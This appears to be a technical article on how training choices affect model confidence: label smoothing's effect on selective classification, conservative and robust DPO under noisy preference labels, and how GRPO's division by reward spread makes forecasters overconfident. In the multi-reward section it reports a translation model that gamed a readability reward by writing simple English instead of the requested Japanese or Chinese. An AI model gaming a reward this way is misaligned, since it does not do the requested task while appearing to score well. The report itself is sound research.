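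Selective classification depends on how a system ranks cases by confidence. The system answers only if its confidence exceeds a threshold and otherwise passes the case on, as when a diagnostic program refers a case to a doctor. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers, and its selective risk is the error rate among those answers. If every confidence falls but the order stays the same, the operator can adjust the threshold to keep both unchanged.

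Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* that smoothing makes a network's confidence worse at ranking its correct answers above its wrong ones. They trained two image classifiers on ImageNet, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-S-16, and a third network that labels each pixel of the street scenes in the Cityscapes dataset. They changed only the smoothing rate between runs and avoided other common techniques that alter the labels. Smoothing slightly reduced the error rate when the networks had to answer everything. As coverage, the share of inputs a network answers, fell, the smoothed networks became worse than the ordinary ones, and higher smoothing rates did more damage. At a maximum error rate of 1% on ImageNet, every smoothed network had a coverage close to zero.

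In one street scene, two pixel classifiers, one trained with label smoothing and one without, both misclassified part of a sidewalk as road. The classifier trained without smoothing ranked those pixels among its uncertain predictions, while the one trained with it ranked them among its most confident.

They also mixed the 40,000 ImageNet test photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same kinds of objects, which the networks had not trained on and recognized less well. Each network then classified only the 9,088 images it was most confident about, a tenth of the total.

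| Smoothing rate | ResNet-50 errors | of which sketches | ViT-S-16 errors | of which sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 168 (1.8%) | 74 | 125 (1.4%) | 35 |
| 0.1 | 470 (5.2%) | 296 | 260 (2.9%) | 102 |
| 0.2 | 774 (8.5%) | 549 | 357 (3.9%) | 161 |
| 0.3 | 905 (10.0%) | 647 | 548 (6.0%) | 294 |

At the usual rate of 0.1, smoothing nearly tripled the errors among ResNet-50's most confident answers and doubled them for ViT-S-16. Much of the increase came from the sketches. So although smoothing lowers a network's average confidence, it made these networks relatively more confident about unfamiliar material.

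The damage also appeared in smaller tests on tiny images from 100 classes and on movie reviews. It was weaker for two tables of customer data, possibly because a network can fit such simple data well. The movie-review and customer-data tests used a smoothing rate of 0.6, far above normal, so they add little evidence about ordinary practice.

These results may explain why some of the most accurate published image models were surprisingly bad at selective classification in earlier large surveys. Xia and colleagues checked the training code and found label smoothing in several of the poor performers, including some whose papers never mention it. Those models also differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the controlled runs.

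### Why smoothing disturbs the order

The formula describes a model that fits the data perfectly, but real networks fit some images better than others. Xia and colleagues looked for the cause in the gradients a network receives before it reaches the optimum.

Under the log loss, the slope for the logit of class k is the stated probability minus the label. Averaged over the possible labels, this is q_k − p_k without smoothing and q_k − (1 − α)p_k − α/K with it. The difference is

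α(p_k − 1/K).

Training moves each logit against its slope, so smoothing adds a downward push of this size. For the class the network chose, p_k is the probability that the choice is right, so the extra push is strongest on the predictions most likely to be right.

Suppose a network that classifies images into 1,000 classes assigns 90% probability to its top class on two kinds of images, and is right 95% of the time on the first kind and 40% on the second. With α = 0.1, smoothing adds an average downward push of about 0.095 to the top logit on the first kind and 0.040 on the second, so it pushes confidence down more where the network is more often right.

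The ordinary log loss still separates the two logits. It pushes the first up by 0.05 and the second down by 0.50, a difference of 0.55. With smoothing, it pushes both down, by 0.045 and 0.540, a difference of 0.495. Smoothing therefore weakens the signal that separates good answers from bad ones by a tenth but doesn't reverse it. The argument is right about the direction of the damage, but a 10% weaker signal doesn't obviously explain three times as many confident errors.

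Xia and colleagues found more direct evidence for the mechanism by comparing right and wrong answers to which a network gave the same probability. The leading logits of the two groups were similar in the ordinary ResNet-50, but in the smoothed network they were higher for the wrong answers, as one would expect if training had held down the right ones. They found the same pattern in the other networks, on images not used in training.

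### Repairing the ranking after training

This difference in the logits also makes a repair possible. The softmax ignores any constant added to all the logits, so the final probability contains no trace of how high they were. Logit normalization, a method from earlier work by Cattelan and Silva, uses a confidence score that does depend on it. The score is the largest logit divided by the overall size of the logits:

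score = largest logit / (sum of |logit|^r)^(1/r).

The operator picks the power r, from 1 to 8 in these experiments, by trying each value on held-out examples. The code first subtracts the average logit, but this average was already close to zero.

For example, suppose the three largest logits are 10, 8 and 8 for one image and 14, 12 and 12 for another, and ignore the rest. Softmax gives the top class a probability of 79% in both cases. With r = 5, the scores are 0.90 and 0.88, so the image with the higher logits ranks lower. A network trained with label smoothing is more likely to have misclassified that image.

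With this score, the smoothed networks nearly matched the ordinary ones at low coverage and kept their better accuracy at full coverage. Normalization made little difference to ordinary networks, whose largest logits carry no extra information about errors. Even with normalization, some areas of the street scenes were still confidently mislabeled. Normalization also requires the logits, so someone who sees only a system's final probabilities can't use it.

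### Better calibration, worse ranking

Much of label smoothing's reputation for making confidence more trustworthy comes from Müller, Kornblith and Hinton's *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019). They measured the expected calibration error of networks trained with and without label smoothing. They also tested temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number chosen after training.

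| Task | Ordinary labels | Ordinary labels, then temperature scaling | Smoothed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small images) | 0.150 | 0.021 | 0.024 |
| ImageNet | 0.071 | 0.022 | 0.035 |
| English-to-German translation | 0.056 | 0.018 | 0.019 |

Smoothing greatly improved calibration in all three tasks, even though it rewards a model for reporting too little confidence. The ordinary networks were overconfident on new data because they had fitted their training labels too closely. Smoothing lowered their confidence, and the two errors roughly canceled. They may not cancel for other data or another smoothing rate. Temperature scaling did at least as well in every task and never changes which answer the network picks, so calibration alone is a weak reason to smooth.

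A network can become better calibrated while getting worse at ranking its answers by how likely they are to be right. Suppose a network assigns 99% confidence to half of its answers and gets 90% of those right, and assigns 90% confidence to the other half and gets 60% of those right. It is badly overconfident, with an expected calibration error of 0.195, but someone who accepts only the more confident half gets 10% errors. A second network gives the same answers with 75% confidence in each. Its calibration error is zero, but its confidence scores don't identify the more accurate half, and a random half contains 25% errors. Label smoothing moves a network part of the way from the first case toward the second.

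Müller and colleagues found signs that smoothing loses information. In translation, it raised BLEU, a score that compares the output with human translations, but made the log loss worse than with ordinary labels at every temperature they tried. In plots of the networks' internal representations of the training images, ordinary labels produced a broad cloud for each class, with some images closer to other classes, whereas smoothed labels produced tight clusters about equally far from each other, since the smoothed label treats all wrong answers alike.

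This loss matters in distillation, where a smaller "student" network learns from the probabilities of a larger "teacher". On handwritten digits, a smoothed teacher made fewer errors than one trained on ordinary labels (0.59% against 0.67%), but its student made more (0.91% against 0.74%). Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) argued in *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* that the two techniques do not generally conflict. In their experiments, smoothing stopped being effective when there were many classes or when a few classes made up most of the data, both of which are true of a language model's vocabulary.

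### Language models after instruction tuning

Instruction tuning, which teaches a language model to follow requests by imitating example answers, tends to make the model overconfident. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, tested whether a smoothing rate of 0.1 during this stage would prevent the overconfidence. They tuned three models on each of three instruction datasets. The table gives the expected calibration error on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, without and with smoothing.

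| Instruction dataset | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.134 → 0.094 | 0.113 → 0.073 | 0.343 → 0.125 |
| Tulu 3 | 0.096 → 0.028 | 0.050 → 0.012 | 0.341 → 0.020 |
| OpenHermes | 0.071 → 0.014 | 0.038 → 0.016 | 0.353 → 0.016 |

MMLU accuracy changed by at most about one percentage point. Calibration also improved on two other multiple-choice tests, ARC-Easy and HellaSwag. However, the printed HellaSwag results for Mistral and Gemma after Alpaca tuning are identical to the last digit, which suggests a copying error.

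These gains resemble the ones Müller and colleagues found in image networks. In both cases, accuracy and calibration error would not show whether smoothing had made confident mistakes harder to detect, as Xia and colleagues found. Multiple-choice tests also compare only a few options, so they don't show what happens to the small probabilities that smoothing spreads over the rest of the vocabulary.

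Smoothing helped less in small models with large vocabularies. Among Llama 3 models tuned on the same data, the benefit was clear at eight billion parameters and much smaller at three billion and one billion. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a limit on how confident a model can become. A language model computes each token's logit by combining the numbers in its last hidden layer with a set of weights for that token. If those numbers and weights are bounded in size, a narrower hidden layer allows only smaller differences between logits, while a larger vocabulary adds competing tokens. Both raise the minimum entropy, or spread, of the model's predictions. A model that cannot concentrate its probability has little overconfidence to correct, and smoothing can only lower its confidence further.

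The Llama results fit this account, but the Gemma results fit it less well. Gemma 2 2B has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and a hidden layer only 2,304 numbers wide, yet it was the most overconfident model in the table and gained the most from smoothing. Huang and colleagues attribute this to Gemma 2's cap on its logits, which they believe lets small models become overconfident. But by their own formula, smaller logits raise the minimum entropy, so a cap should make overconfidence harder. That minimum also depends on the size of the weights and hidden values, which can differ greatly between models. A programmer therefore can't predict from vocabulary and width alone whether smoothing will help.

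Memory is another obstacle to label smoothing, because the smoothed loss includes a logit for every token in the vocabulary. Efficient code for the ordinary log loss can avoid storing all of these logits. In one test, a standard implementation needed 28,000 megabytes for the loss and its gradients, while a version by Huang and colleagues needed 1,164.

### Smoothed preferences and a finite margin

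Language models also learn from pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on these pairs without a separate reward model. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that when DPO appeared in May 2023, many groups were struggling to reproduce the more complicated reinforcement-learning process with open models, and that DPO made this research much more accessible.

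DPO compares the policy π with a frozen copy from before training, π_ref. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, the margin is

m = β × [log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − log(π(l)/π_ref(l))].

The margin m measures how far training has raised the preferred response, w, relative to the rejected one. The constant β sets how strongly DPO holds the policy near its starting point. DPO treats σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) as the probability that a person would prefer w, and the loss for the pair is −log σ(m). This loss keeps falling as m rises, so if each pair appears once with a definite label, the best margin is infinite and β no longer holds the policy near its starting point.

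In 2023 Eric Mitchell proposed a smoothed version called conservative DPO. It gives the recorded preference a weight of 1 − α and the opposite preference a weight of α:

loss = −(1 − α) log σ(m) − α log σ(−m).

The slope in m is σ(m) − (1 − α), so the loss is lowest where σ(m) = 1 − α, which means

m = ln((1 − α)/α).

For α = 0.1 the target is ln 9, or about 2.2. For α = 0.01 it is 4.6. Past this point the slope changes sign and training pulls the responses back together. (The formula of Szegedy and colleagues would put only α/2 on the opposite label, so a rate of 0.1 in conservative DPO corresponds to 0.2 in theirs.)

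The limit still allows large changes because the margin includes the factor β. If β is 0.1, a margin of 2.2 means that training has multiplied the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one by e²², or about 3.6 billion. The target is still finite, and α sets it directly.

### Tests with noisy preferences

Smoothing makes the training target finite but does not correct wrong labels, although people often recommend it for preference data because the labels contain many errors. The paper *RE-PO* lists annotator mistakes, inconsistent instructions and careless or hostile feedback among the causes. If a fraction ε of the labels have flipped at random, the data already understate how strongly people prefer one response, and smoothing understates it further. Suppose everyone prefers response w but 40% of the labels are wrong. Plain DPO's best estimate of the preference is 60%. Smoothing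 at the same rate of 0.4 lowers it to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%, close to the 50% that would mean no preference.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proposed a loss that undoes the flips:

loss = [(1 − ε) × (loss on the recorded label) − ε × (loss on the opposite label)] / (1 − 2ε).

The minus sign is the important difference from conservative DPO. This loss equals the DPO loss on clean labels when averaged over random flips at rate ε. It belongs to the same family as the noise corrections of Patrini and colleagues. *To Smooth or Not?* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2021) shows that those corrections are a form of label smoothing with a negative rate when flips are equally likely in both directions.

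To test it, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, a small, older language model, to continue movie reviews in a positive tone. They flipped 40% of the preference labels and scored the results with a separate sentiment model.

| Training method | Mean score with flipped labels |
|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.88 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.83 |
| Robust DPO | 0.99 |
| PPO, ordinary reward model | 0.78 |
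| PPO, reward model with smoothed labels | 0.87 |
| PPO, reward model with robust loss | 0.94 |

With clean labels, plain DPO and plain PPO both scored 0.99. Smoothing helped when used to train PPO's reward model but not when used to train the policy directly. Plain DPO's score fluctuated considerably. Partway through training it dropped to 0.72, while conservative DPO scored 0.82, so which of the two scores higher depends on when training stops.

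Chowdhury and colleagues then used Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses, where the true noise rate is unknown. Another language model judged how often each policy's responses beat the ones people had preferred. For Llama 2 7B, the improvement over the untrained policy was 45.8% with plain DPO, 39.2% with conservative DPO and 51.2% with robust DPO. The methods ranked in the same order for GPT-2 Large. The researchers chose the rate of 0.1 because it worked best for robust DPO and then reused it for conservative DPO, which may have put conservative DPO at a disadvantage.

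The gradients help explain why smoothing did so little against noise. DPO weights each pair by 1 − σ(m), so it learns most from pairs whose label contradicts the policy's current ranking. *ROPO* (2024) points out that this amplifies wrong labels, which are likely to contradict a good policy. Chowdhury and colleagues proved that conservative DPO subtracts α from every weight. Suppose a mislabeled pair has a weight of 0.95 and a correctly labeled pair that the policy has mostly learned has a weight of 0.15. With α = 0.1, the weights become 0.85 and 0.05, so the mislabeled pair goes from about 6 times the other's weight to 17 times. As in the image classifiers, smoothing proportionally reduces the weight of cases the model already gets right more than that of other cases.

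Robust DPO instead adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to every weight, or 0.125 when ε is 0.1. This makes the influence of the pairs more equal, but a pair's weight never approaches zero, however large its margin. If a pair appears only once, its loss falls toward minus infinity as the margin grows. Xia and colleagues make the same objection to negative smoothing in classifiers, and they couldn't train stably enough to test it. Robust DPO was stable over the 1,000 steps of the movie-review experiment, but it lacks the finite target that was the original reason for smoothing.

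A policy can match smoothed preferences and still produce poor responses. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) illustrates this with an example in which conservative DPO fitted the preference data well but made a low-reward response the most likely one, while plain DPO could put probability on high-reward responses. Conservative DPO remains a standard baseline, for example in *DARC* (2026). Some newer methods discourage confidence more selectively. *DPO-PRO* penalizes overconfidence on pairs where the evidence of a preference is weak, whereas label smoothing sets the same target margin for a near tie as for a pair on which every annotator would agree.

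## Dividing by the spread of rewards: how GRPO made forecasts overconfident

GRPO rescales rewards after scoring, when it calculates how strongly to reinforce each response. This differs from a log floor, which changes the score itself, and from a smoothed label, which changes the answer the model is scored against. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) found that GRPO's rescaling can make a model report near-certainty about almost everything, even when it is trained with a scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts.

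### What GRPO divides by

Researchers at DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024. The model writes a group of responses to each prompt, and the algorithm gives each response the advantage

(reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε).

The standard deviation measures the spread of the group's rewards. In the earlier example of two right answers out of eight, it is 0.433, so dividing by it turns the advantages of 0.75 and −0.25 into 1.73 and −0.58.

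Dividing by the standard deviation puts every prompt's rewards on the same scale, so one learning rate can work for rewards from 0 to 1 and for rewards from −50 to 50. Ye and colleagues set ε, which prevents division by zero, to 10⁻⁶. With right-or-wrong rewards, ε has no other practical effect, because the smallest nonzero standard deviation in a group of eight is 0.33.

However, the division discards the size of the differences between rewards. In a group of two, the better response gets an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, whether their rewards differ by a thousand points or a hundredth of a point. If one response in a group of 16 earns −1 and the others earn 0, its advantage is −3.87, the same as if it had earned −1,000. In such a group, an enormous penalty for a rare disaster therefore deters the model no more than a mild penalty would.

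### Two forecasting experiments

Bereket and Leskovec trained models to state the probability that the answer to a question is "yes". They rewarded each forecast with its log score on the recorded answer. The answers were partly random, so even a perfect forecaster could not know them in advance.

Bereket and Leskovec's first task used artificial data. They assigned 10,000 questions to 20 categories, drew a true rate of "yes" answers for each category at random between 0 and 1, and drew the answers from those rates. The "language model" was a table of adjustable numbers that chose one of 99 reports, from 1% to 99%, for each category. After training with ordinary GRPO, it reported 1% for every category with a true rate below one half and 99% for every category above it. When they removed the division, the reports matched the true rates.

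The second task used Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, and data from a CRISPR gene-editing experiment in which biologists lowered the activity of about 2,000 genes and measured the effects in individual cells. Each question gave the model the name of a gene and a list of 15 marker genes that described a pattern of cell activity. The model stated the probability that suppressing the named gene would strongly affect the pattern. The test questions were about genes whose suppression was not covered in the training data.

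| Measure | Artificial data, with division | Artificial data, no division | CRISPR, with division | CRISPR, no division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.239 | 0.002 | 0.292 | 0.036 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Accuracy | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

A complete collapse to the extremes would produce the calibration error of 0.239. If true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, those above 0.5 average 0.75, 24 points below a stated 99%. AUROC fell because a model that reports only two probabilities cannot rank a 95% category above a 55% one. Accuracy depends only on whether a forecast is above or below 50%, so a team that monitored accuracy alone would not have noticed the problem.

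PPO had a calibration error of 0.038 on the CRISPR task. RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group but does not divide by the spread of rewards, had an error of 0.040. For the three methods other than GRPO, Bereket and Leskovec evaluated the saved model with the best validation reward. They evaluated GRPO at the same late step, even though its validation reward had started to fall early in training, because they wanted to see where it would converge. Stopping GRPO at its best point would probably have produced a less overconfident model.

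They also ruled out clipping, another stabilizer, as the cause. PPO and GRPO usually clip the ratio between a response's new and old probabilities. On the artificial data, Bereket and Leskovec reused each batch for ten updates with the common clipping limit of 0.2 and with a very tight one of 0.001. Under either limit, the calibration error was 0.239 when they divided by the standard deviation, the same as without clipping, and 0.005 when they didn't. All the CRISPR runs used clipping, and only the one that also divided by the standard deviation was badly calibrated.

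### Why the division favors extreme reports

Each training question has one recorded answer, so all the responses in a group are scored against the same outcome. The two possible outcomes produce different spreads of rewards, so GRPO divides by a different number depending on which outcome occurred.

Suppose an event has a true probability of 70% and a group contains two reports, "70%" and "99%". The table shows what happens to the "99%" report.

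| Outcome | Chance | Reward for "70%" | Reward for "99%" | Advantage of "99%", mean subtracted | Advantage of "99%", after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 70% | −0.357 | −0.010 | +0.17 | +1 |
| No | 30% | −1.204 | −4.605 | −1.70 | −1 |
| Average | | −0.611 | −1.389 | −0.39 | +0.40 |

Without the division, the occasional heavy loss from claiming 99% outweighs the frequent small gains. The division makes the loss and the gain equal in size, so only how often each occurs matters. So in any group of two different reports, the higher one has a positive average advantage whenever the event is more likely than not.

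For larger groups, Bereket and Leskovec derived an approximate formula. Let σ₁ be the typical spread of rewards when the event occurs and σ₀ the spread when it does not. GRPO multiplies the contribution of the first outcome by 1/(σ₁ + ε) and that of the second by 1/(σ₀ + ε). An event with true probability p therefore trains the model as if its probability were

target = [p/(σ₁ + ε)] / [p/(σ₁ + ε) + (1 − p)/(σ₀ + ε)].

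For example, if p is 0.7 and the spread of rewards is 0.1 when the event occurs and 0.3 when it does not, then with a tiny ε the weights are 0.7/0.1 = 7 and 0.3/0.3 = 1. The target is therefore 7/8, or 0.875. A larger ε moves the target back toward the true probability of 0.7.

| ε | Target for a true probability of 0.7 |
|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.875 |
| 0.1 | 0.824 |
| 1 | 0.734 |
| 10 | 0.704 |

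When ε is much larger than both spreads, GRPO divides by almost the same number for either outcome, which is nearly equivalent to removing the division and lowering the learning rate. A programmer who thinks of ε only as protection against division by zero would have no reason to choose such a large value.

### How the error feeds on itself

The target changes with the model's current reports, because σ₁ and σ₀ depend on them. Bereket and Leskovec simulated this for an event with a true probability of 70%. When reports were spread evenly from 1% to 99%, σ₁ and σ₀ were equal and the division caused almost no bias. Once the reports had concentrated around 70%, the division overstated the advantage of reports that were too high, and the overstatement was larger when the reports were close to 100%.

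A short derivation shows why the reports keep moving. Let S₁(q) be the reward for reporting q if the event occurs and S₀(q) the reward if it does not. Under a smooth proper score, a forecaster who believes q cannot gain by changing the report slightly, so the average slope at q must be zero:

q × S₁′(q) + (1 − q) × S₀′(q) = 0.

It follows that the slope of S₀ is q/(1 − q) times as large as the slope of S₁, with the opposite sign. If the model's reports lie close together around q, the spread of the rewards is proportional to the slope, and therefore

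σ₀/σ₁ = q/(1 − q).

This ratio is the odds of q. If ε is negligible, putting it into the formula for the target gives

target odds = true odds × odds of q.

A true probability of 70% has odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. If the model also reports 70%, multiplying the true odds by the reported odds gives target odds of 2.33 × 2.33 = 5.44, a probability of 84%. Once the reports reach 84%, the target is about 93%, and after that 97%. The target is always higher than the current report, so the reports keep rising toward 100%. For a true probability below one half, the same formula pushes the reports toward 0%. Bereket and Leskovec found this pattern on the artificial data. At exactly one half, the target equals the current report, whatever it is.

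The derivation holds for the Brier score as well as the log score. Bereket and Leskovec found the same bias in simulated advantages under the Brier score and suspected that it extends to strictly proper scores in general.

This approximation holds only while the reports are close together and the groups are large. It also fails once the spread of rewards is small compared with ε, because both outcomes then get nearly the same weight and the target returns to the true probability. So a model that could state any probability might, in principle, settle near the true one if its reports became almost identical before they drifted far from it.

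When reports are whole percentages, a tiny ε does not noticeably reduce the bias in any group the model learns from. If even one of 16 reports differs from the others by a single percentage point, the spread of log-score rewards is at least about 0.0025, or 2,500 times an ε of 10⁻⁶. If all the reports agree, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

### Forecasts with many outcomes

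Ye and colleagues extended the analysis to questions with any number of outcomes. They proved that when groups are very large, GRPO trains the model toward a distribution in which outcome k has a probability proportional to

(true probability of k) / (σₖ + ε),

where σₖ is the spread of rewards when outcome k occurs. This equals the true distribution only if every outcome has the same spread.

The distortion doesn't always produce overconfidence. If likelier outcomes have smaller spreads, it always sharpens the forecast or at least doesn't flatten it. Otherwise, it can flatten the forecast or even change which outcome is rated most likely, as this example with a tiny ε shows.

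| Outcome | True probability | Spread, first case | Target, first case | Spread, second case | Target, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.1 | 71% | 0.4 | 26% |
| B | 30% | 0.2 | 21% | 0.2 | 32% |
| C | 20% | 0.4 | 7% | 0.1 | 42% |

A yes/no forecast can also flatten toward 50% for a while. If the true probability is 70% but the reports start around 30%, the target is at first 50% and rises further only after the reports have moved up.

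The theorem also applies when a designer gives rare events more weight. Suppose the designer multiplies the reward by ten whenever a flood occurs, so that the model learns more from the floods it failed to predict. This also multiplies the spread of rewards in those groups by ten, so dividing by the spread cancels the change. Ye and colleagues show that the cancellation is exact when ε is zero. With an ε of 10⁻⁶ it is nearly exact, so the extra weight on floods would have almost no effect.

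To test the theory, Ye and colleagues trained their news-searching forecaster, based on GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters. They ran GRPO with and without the division under two rewards, the Brier score and a log score with a floor. With the division, the model's forecasts became steadily worse during training by both scores, including the one not used as the reward. The table gives the final results on 3,188 test forecasts. The Brier score here is summed over all possible outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2.

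| Measure | Brier reward, with division | Brier reward, no division | Log reward, with division | Log reward, no division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.763 | 0.673 | 0.779 | 0.687 |
| Log score (higher is better) | −2.005 | −1.515 | −2.127 | −1.542 |
| Invalid forecasts | 121 | 3 | 10 | 13 |

The untrained model had a Brier score of 0.731 on the same benchmark, so both models trained with the division ended up worse than before training. The model trained on the Brier reward got worse because it made 121 invalid forecasts, which each received the worst possible score. They account for roughly half of the gap between 0.763 and 0.673. The model trained on the log reward made few invalid forecasts, so its poor score reflects the probabilities it stated. When Ye and colleagues compared only the forecasts that were valid in both runs of a pair, removing the division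 still improved both scores significantly. It did not change accuracy significantly.

They then split the Brier score into components. Reliability measures calibration, and resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that do not. Most of the damage was to reliability. The models trained with the division were more confident than those trained without it, so in these runs the distortion did sharpen the forecasts.

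The theorem assumes that every response in a group draws on the same evidence, but in the experiment the agents ran their own searches and could find different articles. The confidence intervals cover variation between test questions but not between training runs. Even so, the two rewards gave the same result, which agrees with what Bereket and Leskovec found in a much smaller model.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) provides further evidence that the division can move the point where training settles. It studies rewards that depend on the other responses in the group, such as a bonus for diverse answers. In one setting with groups of four, it calculated that training would settle at 0.875 without the division and 0.686 with it. A nine-billion-parameter model trained with the division settled at 0.695.

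### Difficulty bias when answers are simply right or wrong

A given answer to a mathematics problem is always right or always wrong, so dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each problem counts, not the relative weight of different outcomes for the same answer. The standard deviation is small when nearly all of a model's answers to a problem are right, or nearly all are wrong, so dividing by it gives that problem extra weight. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this a "question-level difficulty bias" in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*.

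For large groups the effective objective has a simple form. Without the division, the algorithm maximizes t, the probability of a correct answer. With it, as Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, explain from earlier work, the algorithm maximizes

2 arcsin √t.

The slope of this function is 1/√(t(1 − t)), which is 2 at t = 0.5, 4.6 at t = 0.05 and 10 at t = 0.01. A small gain on a problem the model solves 1% of the time therefore counts five times as much as the same gain on one it solves half the time. The factor is fifty for the method that averages over right answers only, which Davis and Recht showed is close to maximizing log t. Unlike log t, the arcsine function also gives extra weight to problems the model almost always solves.

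A model that answers everything correctly is still the best possible one under either function, so for a mathematics model the division changes only what training emphasizes, not the target. For a forecaster, the division can make the target itself wrong, which more training won't correct.

Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), a version that removes the division by the standard deviation. It also removes a division by response length that had penalized long wrong answers too lightly. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems and found that Dr. GRPO produced much shorter wrong answers without hurting performance. Because they made both changes at once, and the length term affects length directly, this result provides little evidence about the effect of removing the standard deviation.

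They also point out that many reinforcement-learning programs divide by the standard deviation of a whole batch of prompts. This adds no difficulty bias, because every question in the batch shares the same divisor. It should also avoid most of the bias in forecasting, because a single question's outcome hardly affects the spread of a large batch. Neither group of forecasting researchers included this method in their comparisons.

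Extra weight on hard problems can be useful. Bay and Yearick show that the size of GRPO's update for a problem is proportional to √(k(G − k))/G, where k of the G answers are right. In a group of eight, a problem answered correctly once gets 66% of the weight of one answered correctly four times, compared with 44% without the division. Using solve rates from Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems, they estimated that the easiest and hardest problems supply 24.7% of the training signal with the division and 13.9% without it. In a simulation with 6,000 artificial prompts, GRPO improved on the hardest ones while Dr. GRPO stalled on them.

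The division cannot help when every answer in a group is right or every answer is wrong, because all the advantages are then zero. Bay and Yearick estimate that this happens in 44% of groups of eight on Big-Math. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) points out that losing these groups also biases the ones that remain. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, groups of eight with at least one right answer have an average success rate of about 15%, so subtracting the group mean understates how unusual a right answer is. The paper proves that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this error but does not remove it.

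### The case for keeping the division

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* that the division automatically adjusts the step size for each problem. A long training step is risky where the objective curves sharply, because the slope measured at the starting point soon becomes inaccurate. They prove that for right-or-wrong rewards, the curvature of a problem's objective is at most a constant times the variance of its rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore lengthens the steps on problems with low reward variance, where long steps are safer. Under their assumptions, GRPO has a better guaranteed rate of convergence with the division than without it.

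The proof uses a simplified model with exact gradients and one correct response per problem, and it assumes that training on one problem does not affect the others. Ge and colleagues found that this last assumption roughly held early in a real training run but not at the end.

In their experiments, the benefit of the division depended on the stage of training. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on grade-school problems, the division made no difference for the first 100 steps. By step 300, the model trained with the division led by about 3 percentage points on easier problems and 7 on harder ones, and the lead then narrowed. For a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems, results with and without the division were statistically indistinguishable. Dividing by the batch-wide standard deviation gave similar results in the larger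 model, but did worse than GRPO's version in the smaller one.

These findings are compatible with the forecasting results. Ge and colleagues studied problems on which a given answer always earns the same reward, so faster learning still leads to the right answer. A forecaster, however, can predict 70% on two occasions and earn different rewards because the event happened on only one of them.

Their own variant, IS-GRPO, keeps the long steps but removes the difficulty bias. It chooses each problem with probability proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards, then divides by that standard deviation. The two factors cancel on average, so training follows the original objective. IS-GRPO performed slightly better than the other methods in the seven-billion-parameter model. The same method wouldn't remove the bias in a forecaster, because the spread that causes it depends on an outcome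 that the algorithm must not use when it chooses the question.

### Several rewards at once

Designers often add several rewards together, for example one for accuracy and one for style. GRPO then divides the total by its standard deviation, so the reward that varies most has the most influence on the advantage. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that for uncorrelated rewards and large groups, the correlation between each reward and the advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the total's. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first reward has little influence on training.

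They tested this by training language models to translate English, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The readability score varied more, and a Llama model with three billion parameters exploited it by writing simple English when asked for simple Japanese, which earned a readability score of 0.99. It did the same when asked for Chinese. The table shows how often its output was not in Chinese, and how often another language model preferred its translation to the untrained model's.

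| Method | Not in Chinese | Preferred to untrained model | Not in Chinese, with added penalty | Preferred, with added penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.7% | 50.0% | 14.7% | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 33.2% | 1.2% | 71.5% |
| Dr. GRPO | 70.7% | 28.3% | 1.2% | 69.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 71.7% | 0.6% | 74.0% |

Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, failed as badly as GRPO, so the division did not cause the failure. Both methods add the rewards without first adjusting their scales. MO-GRPO divides each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them, which gives uncorrelated rewards equal influence. A direct penalty for writing in the wrong language worked almost as well as MO-GRPO. In the Japanese task, rescaling each reward using a fixed mean and standard deviation measured before training also worked almost as well.

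Ichihara and colleagues note that equal influence may be wrong for a combination such as safety and style, and they suggest adding weights. Dividing each reward by its own spread also enlarges the differences in any reward that barely varies within a group, even if those differences are mostly noise. On a test of following general instructions, with one reward for quality and one for appropriate length, MO-GRPO left both scores close to those of the untrained model, while Dr. GRPO raised the quality score but lowered the length score. Ichihara and colleagues consider MO-GRPO's result the right one when two rewards conflict, but it also means that the training achieved little.

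MO-GRPO would not fix an overconfident forecaster either, because it still divides the forecasting reward by a spread that depends on the outcome. Dividing by a fixed scale measured before training would keep the honest forecast optimal, because the divisor would be the same for every outcome.

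## Gradient clipping and rare, costly examples

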